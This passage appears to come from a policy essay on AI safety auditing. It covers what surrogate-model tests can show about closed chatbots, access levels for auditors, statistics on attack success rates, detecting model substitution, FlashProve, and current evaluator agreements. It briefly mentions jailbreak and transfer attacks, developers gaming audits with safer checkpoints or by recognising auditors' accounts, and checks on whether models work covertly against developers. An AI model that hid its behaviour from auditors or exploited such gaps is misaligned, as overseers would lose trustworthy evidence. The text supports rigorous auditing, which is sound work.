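If a compressed copy disagrees with the original on at most a share *ζ* of the noisy images, it gives the same answer for at least *p* − *ζ* of them. Its guaranteed distance is *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p* − *ζ*), as long as *p* − *ζ* is above one half. With *σ* = 1, *p* = 0.90 and *ζ* = 0.01, the distance falls only from 1.28 to 1.23. Because *p* and *ζ* are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

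In Ugare and colleagues' experiments, the upper limit on disagreement averaged between 0.6% and 1.0% for networks quantised to 8 bits or with 10% of their weights removed. Reusing the original guarantee was up to 4.1 times as fast as computing a new one from scratch.

Measuring the disagreement requires only the two networks' predictions, so an outsider could do it by querying the target. But Ugare and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per image, and the guarantee would cover the closed target only if the target used smoothing. A separately trained surrogate would probably disagree with the target much more often, and with *p* = 0.90, a disagreement of 40% would leave no guarantee.

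*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a result that lets an auditor infer the original network's robustness from a simplified network. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If no score differs between the two networks by more than *τ* on any permitted version of an image, their margins can't differ by more than 2*τ*. So if the simplified network's margin is above 2*τ* on every permitted version, the original classifies them all correctly.

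The limit *τ* is hard to prove because it has to hold for every permitted input, and a tester who can only send queries will never try them all. Someone with the weights of both the surrogate and the target may be able to calculate it. An auditor who distils a copy of a closed chatbot has no proven limit, however closely the copy's answers match the chatbot's on the prompts she tries.

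## Can auditors who see only surrogates certify a closed system?

An auditor who has tested only surrogates can't certify anything about a closed system, because she has never seen how it responds to an attack. She can only list attacks worth trying on it. How much more evidence she needs depends on what she wants to certify.

### Four claims about a target

| Claim about the target | Evidence it requires | What surrogate results add |
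|---|---|---|
| It has a particular flaw | One confirmed success on the target | Attacks to try |
| Its ASR on a stated set of attacks is below a stated figure | Results on the target for a random sample of those attacks | A somewhat more precise estimate |
| Its safeguards withstand attackers with stated skills and resources | Adaptive attacks on the full system | Starting points for those attacks |
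| No attack on it exists | More than any test can provide | Nothing |

One successful attack on the target is enough to prove that it has a flaw, as when Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF through Gmail's defences. But automated judges sometimes flag harmless answers, so the auditor should repeat the attack and have a person read the answers.

To estimate how often attacks work on the target, an auditor must test a random sample from a stated set of attacks, including some that failed on the surrogate. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all failed on the target, for instance, she could report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the attacks in that set work on the version she tested. She couldn't report that the product is 99% safe, because other people will use attacks outside that set.

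Testing whether a product's safeguards withstand determined attackers requires adaptive attacks on the full product. Any claim that the safeguards held must also describe the attackers. For example, an auditor could report that five experienced testers each spent 100 hours attacking the product through its public interface and never got past the safeguards. Another tester with a new idea might still get past them on the first day.

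No amount of testing can show that no attack exists, and even a mathematical proof excludes only the class of attacks it covers.

Surrogate results alone don't show whether the target is vulnerable. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the flowchart attack in PHANTOM seldom worked on Gemma but usually worked on Claude Opus 4.8.

Surrogate results can still help an auditor decide which attacks to try first. In the invented example, 9.5% of the 1,000 attacks worked on the target, compared with 20% of those that had worked on the surrogate. If she could try only ten attacks on the target, she would have about a 63% chance of at least one success by picking them at random, and 89% by picking from the surrogate's successes. The success on the target, rather than the surrogate result, would prove that the target has a flaw.

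When a surrogate is an exact copy of part of the target, such as the public version of Magika, tests on it establish facts about that component but not about the whole system.

### How much access is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, but the two best-known positions both require more than a surrogate. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even querying the target is not enough. They describe black-box, white-box and intermediate (grey-box) access, as well as "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

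Their table of audit techniques lists transfer attacks among those that require only black-box access to the target. An auditor who can't query the target at all has less access than the lowest level they consider.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough to audit a system. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss jailbreaks or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). They can't test an input or output filter separately from the model. Their results also depend on which questions they ask, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

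With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to find stronger attacks, and can retrain a model to see whether it has harmful abilities that it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues argue that a system that resists white-box attacks gives better grounds for confidence. Such resistance isn't conclusive, since Demontis and colleagues found cases where an attack built on a surrogate did more damage than one built on the target itself.

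Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because evidence from queries definitely concerns the system under audit. Evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive; for example, finding harmful documents in the training data doesn't prove that the finished product will repeat them. The same argument counts against surrogates, because a successful attack on a surrogate is evidence about a different system.

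Black-box access also has practical advantages, according to Cen and Alur. The developer doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. Auditors can use the same test on different systems and keep using it when a developer changes its training methods. The tests are relatively cheap, and auditors can run them before release or use them to examine situations that haven't yet come up.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They suggest adding grey-box access or evidence from related open models where necessary, so surrogates would supplement queries. The disagreement is mainly about how much the extra access adds. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that works for many companies can't be tailored to every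 system. Casper and colleagues think that the more scrutiny an audit is meant to provide, the more access it needs.

For jailbreaks, Casper and colleagues have the better argument when an audit is meant to show that safeguards withstand determined attackers, because an auditor with weak attack methods will overestimate the safeguards. Black-box access is enough to confirm a flaw or estimate how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, provided the auditor queries the real product.

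### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, as a court does, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it.

Suppose a rule allows an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 1%, and the auditor tries 300 random attacks on the target. The rule can presume either that the product fails or that it complies, and the auditor wants no more than a 5% risk of wrongly overturning that presumption. If the rule presumes failure, the developer passes only if no attack succeeds, which would happen 4.9% of the time at a true ASR of 1%. If the rule presumes compliance, the auditor needs at least seven successes to overturn it. At a true ASR of 1%, six or more successes would occur 8.3% of the time, and seven or more would occur 3.3% of the time.

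Any result from one to six successes would therefore fail the product under the first presumption and pass it under the second. Regulators have to choose one, and the choice is especially important when auditors have little access. An auditor with no results from the target can't overturn either presumption, so under a presumption of compliance, a developer that refuses access will always pass.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

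Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone could steal a model's weights through an auditor, the auditor might learn trade secrets, and thorough audits take a lot of expert time.

To reduce the risk of theft, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the weights through an interface that prevents copying. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under contracts like those that other industries use for audits. Some computing tasks would be slower, and the developer could see what the auditors were testing, which might help it prepare for the next audit.

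Trade secrets are a stronger objection to opening the code and training data than to allowing queries. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report the claim, call it unsubstantiated. But even if Google was right, its argument supports letting auditors query the target.

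None of these objections justifies denying an auditor access to a product that is already on sale, since customers can query it too. A developer might reasonably worry about helping someone search for dangerous jailbreaks, but it can verify the auditor's identity and control what she publishes about methods.

A regulator can require different levels of access for different audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which distinguish audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, along with requirements for secure access, continuing reviews and independent auditors. In such a scheme, a surrogate-only test could serve as preparation for an audit, with no assurance level of its own. If it had one, a company might present the cheapest kind of test as a lower grade of certificate.

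### When the developer supplies the model

A developer may offer the auditor a copy of its model, a private interface or an early version. These can be much better surrogates than an unrelated open model, because they may have the same weights as the product. But the developer wants a good result, so it has a reason to choose a version safer than the one its customers will use.

Without building a special model, a developer could supply whichever of several checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) refused the most requests, or add a stricter system prompt, which can greatly change a model's attack success rate. It could also give the auditor an interface with tighter filters, or recognise her accounts and treat them differently.

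Honest mistakes can cause the same problem. A developer may update a model after the audit or compress it to reduce costs. The auditor should therefore check that the tested system matches the deployed one even if she trusts the developer.

Most research on checking a model's identity concerns the opposite suspicion, that a provider is secretly giving customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or retrained version, or a completely different model. The provider may not have intended the change. A good test has to detect substitutions without falsely flagging honest providers.

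Some tests compare a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a reference model. *CertClaim* (2026) describes one that uses completions of Wikipedia text and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its simplest form, this is

MMD² = *P*(two service answers match) + *P*(two reference answers match) − 2 × *P*(a service answer matches a reference answer).

If the reference model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, while a substitute gives each answer half the time, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. It would be zero if both models answered "yes" at the same rate. Practical tests use many questions and count similar answers as partial matches.

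Changing a setting can look like changing the model. If the provider keeps the reference model but halves its temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely, the share of "yes" answers rises from 70% to about 84%, giving an MMD² of about 0.04. *CertClaim* describes this as a general problem with tests based on only one configuration of the claimed model. Such a test may fail an honest provider that changes its system prompt and pass a retrained version of the model. The same problem affects "fingerprinting" tests, which identify a model from its answers to special questions, such as ones at the edge of its knowledge that it repeatedly gets wrong.

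Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If 10% of answers in the example come from the substitute, the difference between the two sets of answers shrinks to a tenth, and MMD² falls to a hundredth, or 0.0008. The auditor would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that tests based only on outputs often fail against realistic substitution. Many alternatives assume privileged access that outside auditors don't have.

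A developer could retrain a model to refuse more harmful requests while barely changing how it completes Wikipedia articles. A test that compares the supplied model with the public product on ordinary text might therefore fail to distinguish them, even if one is easier to jailbreak. The auditor would do better to send the same random sample of attacks to both, using accounts that the developer can't link to her. A large difference in attack success rate would show that the audit result doesn't apply to the product, whatever the cause.

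### Proving which model answered

Cryptography offers stronger evidence of a model's identity. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a set of weights and then proves that a given response came from them. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it doesn't reveal the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that such a system would also help outside evaluators, who currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

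An auditor could ask for proofs during the audit, then check that responses from the public product match the same commitment. If a provider used a different model for 10% of responses, 29 random checks would be enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one, because the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The auditor would have to choose which responses to check after the provider had sent them. Otherwise, the provider could use the audited model only for those.

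She would need only modest resources to check the proofs. According to Pogorelec, a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes and can be checked in about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor, so checking 29 would take a little over eight minutes. Producing a proof takes much more computing, roughly 72 times as much as the response itself. A provider that proved one response in 1,000 would need about 7% more computing power.

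FlashProve is still a prototype, and its team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. They verified the protocol with the proof checker Lean, but don't promise that the running code exactly matches it. FlashProve's proofs also cover only the model. A developer could serve the audited weights to everyone but use stricter filters for the auditor, so the auditor would still need to test the full product through ordinary accounts.

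### What auditors get now

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, developers gave outside auditors only black-box access and limited documentation, as far as the public knew. A few organisations now have far better access.

OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. These checkpoints help testers find problems before release, but they are surrogates for the finished product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The assessors included private groups and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes.

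One of those groups was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In June 2026, it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after testing the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning. This access helps separate a model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

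Some evaluators have also tested models that the public can't use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were each using internally. This let METR observe behavior that no surrogate test could have shown.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

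METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is among the first results of such access. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An outsider relying on public information would therefore have missed most of that evidence. Readers can't check it either, although METR could disclose where its findings depended on redacted material.

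In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Depending on what an evaluation needs, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. One claim they will assess is that strong testing doesn't lead models to work covertly against their developers' intentions. Assessing this claim requires an active search for failures.

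OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee.

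These arrangements mostly concern whether models pursue unwanted goals during training or internal use, and how well companies monitor them. An assessor can therefore have deep access to a company without measuring how easily outsiders can jailbreak its public products. Most other researchers still have only ordinary customer access, or none.

### What the rules require

Six companies in the United States have promised to hire auditors but have not publicly agreed what those auditors may examine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board.

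The companies later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives these terms but does not mention any right to test models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

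Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, which would be hard to do without testing the real systems. But under the published terms, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, then decide later to show it a surrogate instead.

The audit industry has noticed the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who do less work. Both writers earn their living from audits, so they have an interest in formal standards, but the concern is reasonable. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who insists on testing the deployed product may lose the contract to one who accepts a surrogate. Cen and Alur distinguish such hired auditors from third-party auditors, such as regulators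 and journalists, whom the company doesn't hire.

A separate US framework gives the federal government early access to advanced models. The government has kept the framework confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell exactly what the government may test or whether it shares that access with independent auditors.

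The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so these evaluators can confirm flaws and estimate rates on the target itself. The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. But developers select the evaluators and don't have to provide access to models exempted as similarly safe to another model.

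Older audit laws tend to specify how often an audit must happen and the penalty for skipping it. According to Cen and Alur's survey, for example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to have an independent audit every year, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments, but doesn't make them reveal trade secrets. Casper and colleagues found that calls for AI audits often didn't specify the form of access, and the White House accord doesn't either.

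### Why surrogate audits are still worth doing

Surrogates may be the only option for researchers who can't access a restricted or unreleased model. Tests on similar open models can at least identify dangers that someone with access should check.

Testing a closed product without permission can also be risky. The provider may suspend the researcher's account, and she might even face legal action. The EU code protects evaluators who qualify under it, but a student with a good idea may not qualify. She can attack an open model on her own computer without asking the closed model's provider.

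Surrogate tests can also provide an early warning. If an attack works on several unrelated open models, that is a good reason to try it on closed ones, which their developers can do much more easily than outsiders. A regulator could require developers to test reported attacks promptly and publish the results. This would provide evidence from the target itself without requiring the researcher to have access to it.

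Perhaps the best argument for surrogates is that they are open, so other researchers can download the same model, repeat the attacks and look for mistakes. They can't do that with METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic. A fully reproducible result about an open model may advance research more than a conclusion about a closed model that readers have to take on trust. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Researchers can use open models to improve those methods without waiting for permission.

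All these arguments support running surrogate tests and publishing them, but not using the results to certify the target. A surrogate is more useful when the target is harder to access, though that difficulty doesn't make the surrogate evidence any stronger.

### What a surrogate audit should disclose

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A report based partly or wholly on surrogates should therefore disclose at least the following:

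- **The target.** Its exact version, interface and date, the safeguards it had, and how many attacks the auditor sent to it. If she sent none, the summary should say so.
- **The surrogates.** Their versions, who supplied them, why the auditor chose them, and how they are known to differ from the target. If the developer supplied one, the report should explain how the auditor checked it against the deployed product.
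- **The attacks.** Where they came from, how many failed, how many attempts each one had, and whether the auditor revised them in response to the target. The report should identify any attacks she left out when she moved from the surrogate to the target.
- **The judge.** The definition of success, and the results of a human check on both apparent successes and apparent failures.
- **The results.** Separate figures for the surrogate and the target, with the rates for plain requests and for repeated attacks.
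- **The auditor's independence.** Who paid for the work, whether the developer could approve or redact the report, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

Some details could help attackers, so the auditor may need to send working attacks to the developer privately. She can still publish the number of attacks, how she found them and what kind of harm they involved.

Auditors should also word their conclusions so that readers don't mistake them for stronger claims. An auditor who had no access to the target might write: "We found 300 attacks that work on this open model. We have not tested them on the company's product and can't estimate how many would work there." After testing some of them on the product, she might write: "We tried 50 of the 300 attacks on the public version on 3 December, and ten succeeded. We chose these 50 because they seemed most promising, so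 20% is not an estimate of the product's overall attack success rate." The ten successes prove that the product has flaws, and the developer can start fixing them.
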